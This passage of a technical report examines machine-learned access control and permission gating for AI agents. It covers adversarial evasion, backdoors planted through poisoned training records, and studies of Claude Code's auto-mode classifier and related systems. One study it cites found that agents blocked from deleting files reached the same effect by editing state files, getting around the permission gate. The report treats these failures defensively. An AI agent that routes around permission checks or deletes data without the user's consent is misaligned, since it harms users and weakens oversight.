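| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG (a neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

An organisation can't avoid the problem just by choosing trees instead of a neural network. STG did best on all three datasets. It learns to switch off less useful inputs, which may have left the attacker fewer fields to exploit, though other differences between the models could also explain its lead.

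Checking records for contradictions may help less than expected. A web page can't have 100% empty links and 20% external links, for example. Earlier researchers found that attacks respecting such constraints succeeded at most 60% of the time, but Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same kind of constraints. A university could reject a record that describes a first-year student with ten years' service, but a careful attacker would avoid such combinations.

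None of these three studies involved access control. An organisation may hold more of its fields in protected systems than a credit company or an intrusion detector can. The figures are therefore better evidence that models can be fragile than of how often an attack on access control would work.

### Withholding information

Requesters can sometimes gain access by withholding an attribute. This is mainly a problem in open systems, where users supply some of their own attributes. Suppose a policy permits project members to read a report but forbids contractors. A contractor on the project could prove membership and omit the "contractor" attribute.

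*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) calls this an attribute hiding attack. The paper's tool first searches for a request that exploits the weakness in a given policy, then for a proof that the policy resists such attacks.

*Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) calls a policy monotonic if removing information from a request never leads to a better decision for the requester. "Monotonic" here refers to the amount of information in the request, not to raising or lowering the value of one input. According to the paper, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi had shown that XACML 2.0 lacks this property.

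A policy language can provide the guarantee under certain conditions. *PTaCL* (2011) proves that, for policies built from particular operators, a system that allows a partial request would also have allowed the full one, provided it grants a request only when "permit" is the sole possible result. The system must therefore deny any request for which missing information leaves a denial possible, including requests from honest users with incomplete records.

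Nobi and colleagues raise the same threat for learned models. Designers have to choose how to represent a missing value, and the model learns from the training data how that value affects decisions. Suppose the university began recording contract types in 2020, so its longest-serving staff have none on file. These people tend to have wide access, so the model may learn to treat a missing contract type as a reason to grant access. The university could avoid this by denying any request that lacks a required value before it reaches the model.

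### Corrupted training records

Altering the training data can affect many future decisions, not just the one affected by altering a request. The attacker might be a supervisor who approves requests, someone who can edit the permissions database, or a user whose requests the organisation later uses for retraining. Some attacks add wrong labels to make the model less accurate. Others create a backdoor by using a few records to train the model to associate a particular pattern with a grant. The attacker can then include the pattern in a request that the model would otherwise deny.

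*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks on two models that detect malicious network traffic. The models had general training on tables and read 2,000 labelled examples when making predictions. With ten corrupted examples, the models classified 96% and 99.7% of malicious records containing the pattern as harmless on one dataset, and 100% and 99.7% on the other.

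Wrong labels alone had much less effect. On the first dataset, with 20% of the labels corrupted, one model was 98.9% accurate and the other 88.2%. The backdoor barely affected accuracy on ordinary requests, which stayed above 99.8% on that dataset even when 20% of the examples contained it. An organisation that tested its access model only on ordinary requests could therefore miss a backdoor, because none of those requests would contain the pattern.

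Nassiri and colleagues also tested XGBoost, but they trained it on clean data, so the backdoor's consistent failure on it isn't evidence that trees resist corrupted records. They cite work by Pleiter and colleagues that found strong backdoors in XGBoost.

They advise treating labelled examples as security-sensitive and checking where they come from. For access control, this means recording who created and approved each authorization tuple. This seems a sensible precaution, especially since an attacker who could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled examples had no consistent effect in their tests, although they tried only one way of choosing them.

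An attacker can corrupt training records even when every label is correct. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers a malware classifier that its owner retrains on newly collected files. Analysts label every file correctly, but the attacker can submit harmless files that contain a chosen pattern. Similarly, in access control, a user could make legitimate requests with such a pattern in a self-reported field. A supervisor would rightly approve them, and the pattern would enter the training data as a sign of permitted access. Training only on reviewed decisions doesn't solve this if the reviewers check the decision but not the metadata.

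Yang and colleagues also found that, in some cases, attacks that worked against the classifier worked less well against drift-detection software. Drift monitoring may therefore provide some protection, although it has a different purpose.

Corrupted logs can mislead policy mining too, but an administrator can read the proposed rule before using it. A rule that granted access to anyone with a strange phrase in their profile would look suspicious. With a learned model, someone must identify the planted records before machine unlearning can help.

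### Repeated attempts

A requester who doesn't know how the model works can learn about it from its decisions, for example by changing a profile field and trying again. The organisation can make this harder by returning only a grant or denial, never the probability, and by limiting how often each account can try. It can also investigate accounts that change their metadata between denied requests. These limits also protect rules, although knowing which attributes a rule requires does little to help someone who can't change them.

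However, attackers may not need many attempts on the real system. Djilani and colleagues altered records to fool one model and then tested them on others. On the credit data, records altered to fool VIME, a neural network, reduced XGBoost's score from 67.9% to 10.2%, about the same as a direct attack. On the phishing data, the most effective transferred attack reduced XGBoost's score to 46.6%, compared with 16.3% for a direct attack. An attacker with similar data could therefore do most of the work of finding effective alterations on a substitute model, where the organisation's limits do not apply.

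The value of a limit also varies by task. When Djilani and colleagues gave one stage of their attack 200 search steps instead of 50, the scores of the two foundation models they tested fell by more than half on the phishing data. The extra steps made no meaningful difference on the credit data, so a limit there would have needed to be much stricter to help.

### Training a model to resist

Adversarial training adds altered records, correctly labelled, to a model's training data so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. Nobi and colleagues suggest it as a defence for access control but leave the problem open. Djilani and colleagues applied a version of it to a foundation model on the credit data and raised its accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%. This is a large improvement, but the model was still wrong on more than half of the records under attack.

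STG did much better, reaching 81.5% after adversarial training. But it had classified only 66.0% of these records correctly before any attack, so the training must also have changed its ordinary decisions. It probably made STG more likely to put records in the class of interest. The measure ignores mistakes on all other records, so a model that put everything in that class would score 100%. An access-control model could become harder to deceive by denying more requests, so anyone testing this defence should also report the true grant rate.

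Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, since an attacker may find a change that the training didn't cover. Methods that do prove robustness often scale poorly to tables with many fields and different kinds of constraints, according to *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025).

### Limiting the fields that requesters control

A monotone model can guarantee that manipulating a field won't help a requester who can change it in only one direction. The university could require that extra catalogue visits never raise the score. Student1 can add visits but can't delete them, so manipulating the log would no longer help. But the model could no longer use extra visits to identify students who need access.

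Requiring a model to be monotone can reduce its accuracy considerably. *More Is Never Less* (2026), which applies monotonicity to malware, cites an earlier monotone tree model whose detection rate dropped by about 13%. The monotonicity guarantee also doesn't cover a field such as research interests, which student1 can change to anything. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone models had the best proven results against added content, but some robustly trained models did better against unrestricted changes.

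Designers can instead limit how much the score depends on fields that are easy to change. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes a property called stability, which bounds how far the score can move when an attacker replaces their values. If the university halved the weights for interests and catalogue visits, together they could add at most 0.55. Student1 could then get no higher than −0.45 without changing departments. In a more complicated model, a student who started at −0.3 could still gain access, so stability protects only denials that are far enough from the threshold.

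The simplest option is to remove the fields that requesters can change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) rejects this option for malware because attackers can at least partly alter almost every property of a program. But a university can get a student's department and title from the registrar. A model that uses only fields the requester can't change is robust against that requester by definition, without any proof about its weights. Requesters could still corrupt its training data if they had some other way to do so.

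Removing easily manipulated fields may make the model less accurate. An organisation could measure this loss by training the model with and without those fields and comparing the true grant rates at the same false grant rate. If the difference were small, there would be little reason to keep them.

The remaining fields need protection on their way to the decision point. The registrar's system can digitally sign each record so that the decision point can detect any later alteration, and an expiry date can stop someone from reusing an old record. These measures help rules and models equally. But a signature shows only where a value came from. If a staff member enters a false department for student1, the registrar's system will still sign the record, and both the rule and the model will treat student1 as a history student.

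## Using a model and a written policy together

An organisation can let a learned model make access decisions and have written rules override it. It can also use the model only to suggest decisions or rules, or to look for mistakes in the written policy. These arrangements differ in who or what makes the final decision, and therefore in which errors remain.

### Requiring both to permit

Suppose the university keeps its rule that students may read their own department's documents, adds a model, and grants a request only if both permit it. Let R(x) be 1 if the rule permits request x and 0 if it forbids it, and define M(x) in the same way for the model. The system's decision is then

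G(x) = R(x) × M(x).

If the rule forbids a request x, R(x) is 0, so G(x) is 0 and the request stays forbidden whether M(x) is 0 or 1. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also holds for a badly trained model or one that an attacker controls.

The system can instead grant a request if either the rule or the model permits it, so G(x) is the larger of R(x) and M(x). If R(x) is 1, G(x) is 1, and the model can't take away access that the rule grants. If R(x) is 0, G(x) equals M(x), so the model decides alone. The rule sets no upper limit on access, so a model that granted every request would open every document to everyone.

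The table shows both designs for student1, a computer science student, with a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Document requested | Rule | Model's probability | Both must permit | Either may permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| document1 (computer science) | Permits | 0.93 | Grant | Grant |
| document1 (computer science) | Permits | 0.20 | Deny | Grant |
| A history document | Forbids | 0.93 | Deny | Grant |
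| A history document | Forbids | 0.20 | Deny | Deny |

If the model and the written rule must both permit access, student1 gains nothing by editing a profile to raise the model's score for a history document, because the rule uses only the department. An attacker can target whichever is easier to manipulate if either one can grant access alone.

When the model and the written policy must both permit a request, the system wrongly grants access only if both make a mistake, but either one can wrongly deny it. If the policy wrongly forbids 3% of legitimate requests and the model wrongly denies 5%, the system denies between 5% and 8% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

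The designer also has to decide what happens if the model fails to answer. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a design in which the model can only make a decision stricter and a missing answer counts as a reason for caution. In access control, this would mean denying the request. It preserves the guarantee, but a model that stopped working would lock everyone out. If either the model or the rule may permit a request on its own, people would keep the access that the rule grants when the model fails.

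### A guarantee only as tight as the rule

The proof covers only requests that the rule forbids. If the university's rule let any student read any document, the proof would still be correct, but student1 could still be allowed to read the history department's files. With a rule that described the right permissions exactly, the model's only possible effect would be to deny legitimate requests.

Rules that limit a model can be useful even if they are much simpler than a full policy. In DLBAC's synthetic dataset, a false grant rate of 5% across all pairs without access would produce about 1.01 million false grants for one operation. If a few broad rules forbade 99% of those pairs, the same error rate on the rest would produce about 10,000. Even a model that granted access to every remaining pair would make no more than about 202,000 false grants.

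Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove the same property for a "shield", a small program that runs after the model and refuses every request on a written deny list. They also prove that the shield makes no difference to dangerous requests that the list omits. A shield can reduce those false grants only if people add more prohibitions, which they often write incorrectly.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured how often deny clauses block requests that a policy's rules permit. One of them and three language models each turned the prose of five public policies into deny clauses, which the researchers then checked against every possible request. Among clauses that faithfully copied an explicit restriction, between 50% and 70% blocked at least one permitted request, depending on who wrote them.

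Clauses usually blocked requests wrongly because the restriction behind them applied only to its own section of the policy. For example, a section on teaching might say that only lecturers may read exam papers, while a later section lets external examiners read them. A clause that denies everyone except lecturers would block the examiners. Other rules granted 97% of the wrongly blocked requests. Without the check, the four sets of clauses would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access that the policies grant.

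Some clauses had the opposite fault and matched no request, so they passed the check but protected nothing. An organisation therefore also needs to confirm that each prohibition blocks at least one request. An organisation without a complete policy can't run the main check in this form, but it could compare its prohibitions with people's existing access and review the conflicts.

The guarantee also depends on accurate records. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati show that the chance of granting a request that should be on the deny list is no higher than the chance that its record hides this from the shield. If the record hides it for one such request in 1,000, the model can grant at most one in 1,000 of them.

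### Rules first, with a model for the gaps

A university can write rules that set both a minimum and a maximum for students' access. One rule might always let students read their own department's documents, and another might bar them from other departments' unpublished research. The system applies these rules first and uses the model only when neither matches, for example when student1 asks for an ordinary history document. The model could then give a joint-degree student access that the university forgot to include in its rules, but it would still wrongly grant some requests that neither rule covers.

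An ordinary attribute-based policy denies any request that no rule permits, so it leaves no undecided requests for the model. The university would have to replace this default with explicit prohibitions and let the model decide where no rule applies. It would also need to settle conflicts between rules, perhaps by following the prohibition or by asking a person.

Using rules first improves accuracy only if the rules make fewer mistakes than the model on the requests they cover. On the other requests, the system behaves exactly as the model would alone. The change in the overall error rate is therefore

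share of requests covered × (rules' error rate − model's error rate),

where both error rates refer to the covered requests. If the rules cover 60% of requests and err on 2% of them, while the model would err on 5%, the overall error rate falls by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 percentage points. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati recommend making this comparison separately for false grants and false denials, because rules that only deny can't make a false grant.

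Mining suitable rules can be difficult. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati generated both permit and deny rules from examples, ranked them, and kept a limited number. With the two most common ranking methods, they kept only deny rules in all 24 tests, because denials far outnumbered grants in the data and deny rules therefore had the most support. A system built this way would deny everything its rules covered, which might be mistaken for strict security.

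A selection method that considered both kinds of rule did better. On a document-management policy, the rules it chose had lower false-grant and false-denial rates than the model. But this held for only one of four model configurations and a limited range of noise in the data, and it didn't hold on a workforce-management policy. Using rules first doesn't always improve accuracy, although explicit prohibitions still provide their guarantee.

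### Rules and roles that a model proposes

Polisma, a system that Jabal, Bertino and colleagues published in 2020, uses classifiers to fill gaps in a mined policy. Nobi and colleagues describe its four steps:

1. It looks for associations between users and resources in a log of past decisions and turns them into rules.
2. It generalises those rules, using the attributes that are statistically significant.
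3. It adds restrictions on what each group of users may do.
4. It applies a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier to requests that the rules don't cover, then turns their answers into more rules.

For example, the log might include a planner in one department reading that department's schedule. The resulting rule could fail to cover a planner in another department who wants to read the schedule there. A classifier may treat the two requests as similar and label the new one as permitted, and Polisma can then generate a rule for it.

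The classifier's answer becomes part of a written policy, so the rules still determine the outcome of each request. A person can review a proposed rule before it takes effect, and a tool like Cedar's can find requests the rule would newly permit. But one bad rule that the reviewer misses can give hundreds of people access. Polisma also assumes the logged decisions are correct, so it can turn old mistakes into rules. The tests on Amazon's data omitted the third step because the resources had no attributes, so they don't show how well the restrictions work.

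Other systems propose role assignments. When a company installs a new application, somebody has to decide which existing roles should include each of its permissions. In 2009 Ni, Lobo and colleagues trained classifiers to make this decision, using assignments that experts had already made. Their real data came from an organisation with 35 business roles and 659 mappings between permissions and roles. They compared 18 algorithms and chose a support vector machine. For most roles, it wrongly assigned between 0% and 5% of the permissions that should have been withheld, and missed between 0% and 30% of those that should have been assigned.

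 In other words, a role could wrongly receive up to five of every 100 permissions that belonged elsewhere.

The system automated 70% of assignments and left 30% for people. That 30% matches the highest of the usual miss rates, so it may be the share of correct assignments that the classifier missed. If so, the system may not have flagged those cases as doubtful, and an administrator might learn of them only when somebody complained. Wrong assignments could do more harm than missed ones, because adding one permission to a role with 200 members gives it to all 200.

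### Sending uncertain requests to a person

A system can refer uncertain requests to a person by using two thresholds on the model's score. It automatically grants requests that score above the upper threshold and denies those that score below the lower one, and it refers the rest.

The costs of errors can determine both thresholds, as they determined the single threshold for Amazon's data. Let c_R be the cost of a review, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. Referring a request is cheaper than granting it if c_R < (1 − p) × c_FG, and cheaper than denying it if c_R < p × c_FD. The system should therefore refer a request when

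c_R / c_FD < p < 1 − c_R / c_FG.

Suppose a false denial has a loss of 1, a false grant 50 and a review 0.2. The system should then deny a request if the probability that it is legitimate is below 0.2, grant it if the probability is above 0.996, and send it for review otherwise. If a review has the same loss as a false denial, review is never the best choice, and the system should use a single threshold to decide between granting and denying.

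The earlier hypothetical test of 1,000 requests shows the effect on workload. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, the requests divide as follows.

| Model's probability | What happens | Should be granted | Should be denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Automatic grant | 120 | 8 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | A person decides | 76 | 232 |
| Below 0.1 | Automatic denial | 4 | 560 |

People would have to review 308 requests, which would take about 15 hours at three minutes each. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the system would make 8 false grants and 4 false denials, compared with 40 and 20 at a single threshold of 0.5.

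But if reviewers approved everything, there would be 240 false grants, six times the 40 under the single threshold. To match the single threshold, reviewers have to reject at least 200 of the 232 bad requests they see. Referral therefore makes security worse if they approve more than about 14% of those requests.

The organisation also needs to audit a random sample of the automatic decisions. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives an example from fraud screening. Out of 3,267 events, the system could approve 2,777 automatically and had to refer the other 490 for review, because the evidence didn't justify any automatic blocking. The 308 audits brought the total to 798 reviews, or 24.4% of the events. The automatic approvals included 41 errors, a rate of 1.48%, which was within the 2% limit.

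### Whether reviewers correct a model's suggestions

In other systems, a model makes a recommendation on every case and a person decides. Several companies sell such tools for managing roles. In Ping Identity's *PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud*, a role-mining program suggests "candidate" roles, with confidence scores and the factors behind them. Authorized users can review, edit and test a candidate role, which becomes active only after approval.

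An older product, CA GovernanceMinder, suggests roles for individual users in two ways, according to Broadcom's documentation. One applies a written rule, such as suggesting the matching role for any user with the title "Sales Manager" who lacks it. The other compares the user with similar users. If people with the same title, manager and office all have the role "Northeast Sales Associate", the tool suggests it for a new colleague. The second method saves work when the colleagues have the right access, but it can also pass on a role they should no longer have.

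The documentation explains how approval works but doesn't show that reviewers catch bad suggestions. Nobody seems to have published an independent study of whether users of such tools correct the recommendations or merely approve them. The closest evidence comes from software development, where people review code that an AI system has written or commented on.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers' approval of AI-written code over time. The approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more likely to approve. The paper's analysis of their comments suggests that they had become used to approving the code and were checking it less carefully, although the increase could be reasonable if they had learned that the code was good.

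A model's comments can also narrow what people look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who received an automated review focused mostly on the code it mentioned. Reviewers of the same program also found more similar kinds of problems. If access reviewers behave the same way, they may check the permissions a tool marks as suspicious and overlook the others. The paper recommends using the automated review only after a person has inspected the code, which could improve quality but wouldn't save time.

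Some methods may reduce this reliance. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026), on AI suggestions in security compliance, cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showing that "cognitive forcing" can help. This means requiring people to think before they accept an answer, for instance by making their own decision first. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. An organisation could also insert a few deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many its reviewers reject.

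A person and a machine that decide independently can match the accuracy of three people with less human work. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and a machine each decide a case, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The first person and the machine are both right in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%, and the second person gets 80% of those disagreements right. Accuracy is therefore 64% + 25.6% = 89.6%, the same as a majority vote of three people, but each case takes an average of 1.32 people. If the first person copies the machine, they never disagree, and accuracy falls to 80%.

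### Running a model in the background

A model can also run in the background while the written policy makes every decision. The system records cases where the two disagree, and somebody investigates them. If the policy grants a request that the model would deny, the user may have too much access. If the policy denies a request that the model would grant, a rule may be missing. The policy's errors remain until somebody corrects them, but the model can't grant or deny anything by itself.

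Nobi and colleagues think neural networks could eventually replace traditional access control, but they neither expect nor advocate an immediate switch. They suggest running DLBAC alongside role-based or attribute-based controls, or using it in the background for monitoring and auditing. If DLBAC and a role-based system give different decisions and the organisation follows the role-based one, it could use that decision to fine-tune DLBAC's neural network.

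When the network and the roles disagree, training the network on the roles' decision would be sensible if a person had investigated and found that the roles were right. But if the organisation always followed the roles and trained the network on their decisions, the network would gradually learn to copy them, including their mistakes. There would be fewer disagreements, and the organisation might wrongly conclude that its access control had improved.

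Reviewing the disagreements can also take a lot of work. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 permissions, of which 200 are excessive, and the model flags 80% of the excessive ones and 5% of the others. Reviewers would have to check 650 permissions, of which 160 would be excessive and 490 legitimate, so only about a quarter of the flags would be right. That is still much better than checking permissions at random, where one in 50 would be excessive. But the model would probably miss excess access that a whole department has had for years.

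An organisation considering a learned decision model could use a silent trial to see how the model performs on real requests. The organisation could count the false grants and false denials the model would have made, as long as people reviewed a random sample of the cases where the model and the policy agreed. Without that review, the organisation would miss the mistakes that the model and the policy had in common.

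## Permission decisions for AI agents

Most of the requests so far have come from people, but AI agents can also make them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a user's task by choosing actions such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. Each action is a tool call, which specifies a tool and its argument values, for example delete_file with the path "build/cache.tmp". An access control system can intercept the call and grant or deny it before it runs.

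An agent usually works with the permissions of the user who started it, but the user wants it to use only some of them, for one task. Often the only record of which ones is an instruction such as "clean up the project". A user may be allowed to delete every file in a project and still not want an agent to do so.

### Two questions about deleting files

Suppose student1 gives an agent that instruction. The agent proposes to delete the contents of the "build" folder, which the computer can regenerate, and three old drafts in the "notes" folder.

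A written rule can easily settle whether an agent may delete files in a particular folder. For example, it could permit delete_file only when the path leads inside "build". The decision point needs only the tool's name and the path, and it reaches the same decision each time it receives the same request. It must resolve the path first, because "build/../notes/draft1" begins with "build" but leads to the notes folder.

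Whether student1 wanted the drafts deleted is harder to determine. The drafts might be clutter or the only record of three months' work. The answer depends on what "clean up" meant, on anything student1 said earlier, and perhaps on what the drafts contain. Nobody could list in advance every sentence that authorizes a deletion. A language model can make a reasonable guess, but if student1 hasn't thought about the drafts, the only way to find out is to ask student1.

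The rule does not need this information because somebody has already decided that deletions in "build" are acceptable whatever the user wants. If student1 had added "but leave the build folder alone", the rule would still allow the agent to empty it.

A command's text also doesn't always show what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which is meant to delete old build files and then build the program again. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the "build" folder, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A decision maker that reads only the command has to treat both requests alike, just as one that reads only attributes can't distinguish two employees with identical attributes.

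### Language models at the decision point

Researchers have also used language models to decide ordinary access requests, as Zisad and Hasan did with requests involving homework. *Agentic-ZTA* cites two other examples. In LACE, by Cheng and colleagues (2025), a language model reads the relevant parts of a policy and decides who may use internet-connected devices. Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024) combine language models with formal policy specifications so that people can trace the decisions. *Agentic-ZTA* criticises such systems for failing to enforce their decisions or withdraw access if circumstances change during a session.

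In *Agentic-ZTA*'s own design, the agents are the decision makers. The requesters are simulated drones, vehicles and sensors in a military coalition. The system handles a request as follows:

1. The enforcement point intercepts the request and adds details of the user, device, session and certificate.
2. A coordinating agent passes it to one or more of three core agents, which deal with identity, certificates and threats.
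3. Each core agent searches its own collection of written policies for up to five rules that resemble the request, and a language model reads them alongside it.
4. The agent returns a decision, a trust score from 0 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1, and its reasons. If any core agent denies the request, the process ends there.
5. Otherwise, supporting agents assess matters such as the state of the device's software, and return the same kinds of output.
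6. The system combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold for the part of the network that holds the resource.

The combined score is an average weighted by confidence. If agent i gives a trust score sᵢ with confidence cᵢ, the result is

T = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ.

Suppose three agents each give a score of 1 with confidence 0.9, and a fourth, which has found outdated software, gives a score of 0.2. T is the average score weighted by confidence. If the fourth agent's confidence is 0.3, T is 2.76 / 3.0 = 0.92, and the system grants access to a classified network, where the threshold is 0.85. If its confidence is 0.9, T is 2.88 / 3.6 = 0.80, and the system denies access. The formula is fixed, but a language model supplies the scores and confidences, and *Agentic-ZTA* doesn't report whether the model's confidence is calibrated.

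The paper argues that a compromised agent could block access but never grant it alone. This holds only if another agent would notice the problem. If only the identity agent detects a cloned certificate, its failure may be enough to let the intruder in. All the agents use the same model, Llama 3.1, with different instructions and policies, so they may miss some of the same problems.

### What the 160 requests show

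*Agentic-ZTA* reports 95.0% accuracy on 160 requests, half of which should have been granted and half denied. It treats a denial as the positive result, so 93.9% of the system's denials were correct (precision), and it denied 96.3% of the requests it should have denied (recall). In the terms used for employee access, the system made 3 false grants and 5 false denials, for a false grant rate of 3.75% and a true grant rate of 93.75%. The published table of outcomes instead lists 78 requests that should have been denied and 82 that should have been granted, but this discrepancy is too small to matter much.

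The sample size matters more. With 3 false grants in 80 requests, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

The requests were also synthetic and fairly easy. All 80 legitimate ones had valid certificates, up-to-date software and a single session, while the others had recorded faults, such as failed authentication checks, outdated patches or several sessions at once. The designers wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules, which made no mistakes on the 160 requests. The rules decided a request in 0.7 milliseconds, while the agents took 46 seconds, or 134 seconds if the request also needed the supporting agents. A batch of 50 took the agents 82 minutes. The agents ran without a graphics processor. Better hardware would speed them up, but they would have to run tens of thousands of times faster to match the rules.

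The designers accept that their system's advantage isn't accuracy. They argue it can respond to threats that nobody has written a rule for and adapt quickly when a policy changes. Their test included no new kinds of threat, so it doesn't support the first claim. Changing a data-sharing policy in the collection did change the decision without retraining, which is some evidence for the second.

However, this works only if the search finds the changed rule. In a test with seven rules and seven queries, each describing one of the rules, the search ranked the right rule first six times and second once. Finding one rule among thousands of similar ones would be much harder.

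### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files, and they approved 93% of these prompts. In auto mode, a classifier, itself a language model, makes the decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools, searches and edits to files inside the project run without a check. The classifier decides most other actions, including shell commands.

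The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons about the same request before giving its own answer. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output.

Anthropic calls a blocked harmless action a false positive, which the table counts as a false denial.

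| Type of error | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials in everyday use by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False grants for real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| False grants for synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false denials but more than doubles the false grants. The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine actions out of 52, and the real rate could be between about 8% and 30%.

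Even a false denial rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of those and about 40 harmless ones. This is tolerable because the agent receives the reason for the block and can usually try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

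In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better, but probably not enough to close such a large gap.

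Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people who use auto mode may do different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

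### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on harder requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or acceptable risks were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped.

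Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions that did, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say that their tasks differ too much from everyday use for these figures to contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also ran their test in April 2026, before some of Anthropic's later improvements.

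Auto mode did worst on cleanup tasks, where it missed 92.9% of the bad actions. When the usual deletion command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. The classifier didn't receive these edits, so a better classifier wouldn't have caught them. Written rules have the same weakness if they restrict the delete command but let the agent empty a file.

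Wu and colleagues tested whether information about a command's actual effects improves permission decisions. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records the changes. A language model then reads a summary of these changes and decides whether they fit the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

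The tasks came in two sets. The first has 682 coding tasks in which carelessness or hidden instructions can cause harm. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool that looks harmless deletes or overwrites a file, and each is paired with a nearly identical task whose tool is harmless.

| Decision maker | Harm in the first set | Harm in the second set | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
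| CARE (written rules, with a language model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper alone | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In this test, Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results don't measure the version that Anthropic's customers use. But Caper used the same model inside Claude Code and did far better, which suggests that the extra information explains the difference. When the researchers had a model predict a command's effects instead of observing them, harm in the second set was only 3.9%, but the approver was overcautious and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

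The second set provides little evidence about consent, though. Given the observed effects, an approver that never saw the user's request allowed harm in only 1.0% of the tasks and blocked none of the twins. A tool that secretly destroys source code is bad whatever the user asked for. In contrast, knowing that the agent will delete Student1's drafts isn't enough to decide whether it should.

Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so the researchers switched off the copy's network access. A malicious program might detect the copy and behave harmlessly until later, but the researchers didn't test this.

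### Written rules over tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) proposes an explicit policy language for agents. A rule names a tool, permits or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might permit emails only to a certain address. As in Cedar, prohibitions override permissions, and the system denies any call that no rule permits. It does not use a language model to check calls.

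People write the general rules, such as an organisation's ban on sending customer data to outsiders, and these override everything else. Nobody could write separate rules for every task, so a language model drafts the task-specific rules from the user's request. It can also propose changes as the agent learns more, for example when a colleague's email shows that the task requires another tool.

A solver checks each proposed change. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy permits and A(P′) the set under the new one, the solver checks whether

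A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A policy change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. Suppose the draft policy for student1's task permits deletions anywhere in "build". A proposal to limit deletions to temporary files there would take effect automatically, but a proposal to allow them in the notes folder too would need approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if something the agent read has misled the model that drafts the rules.

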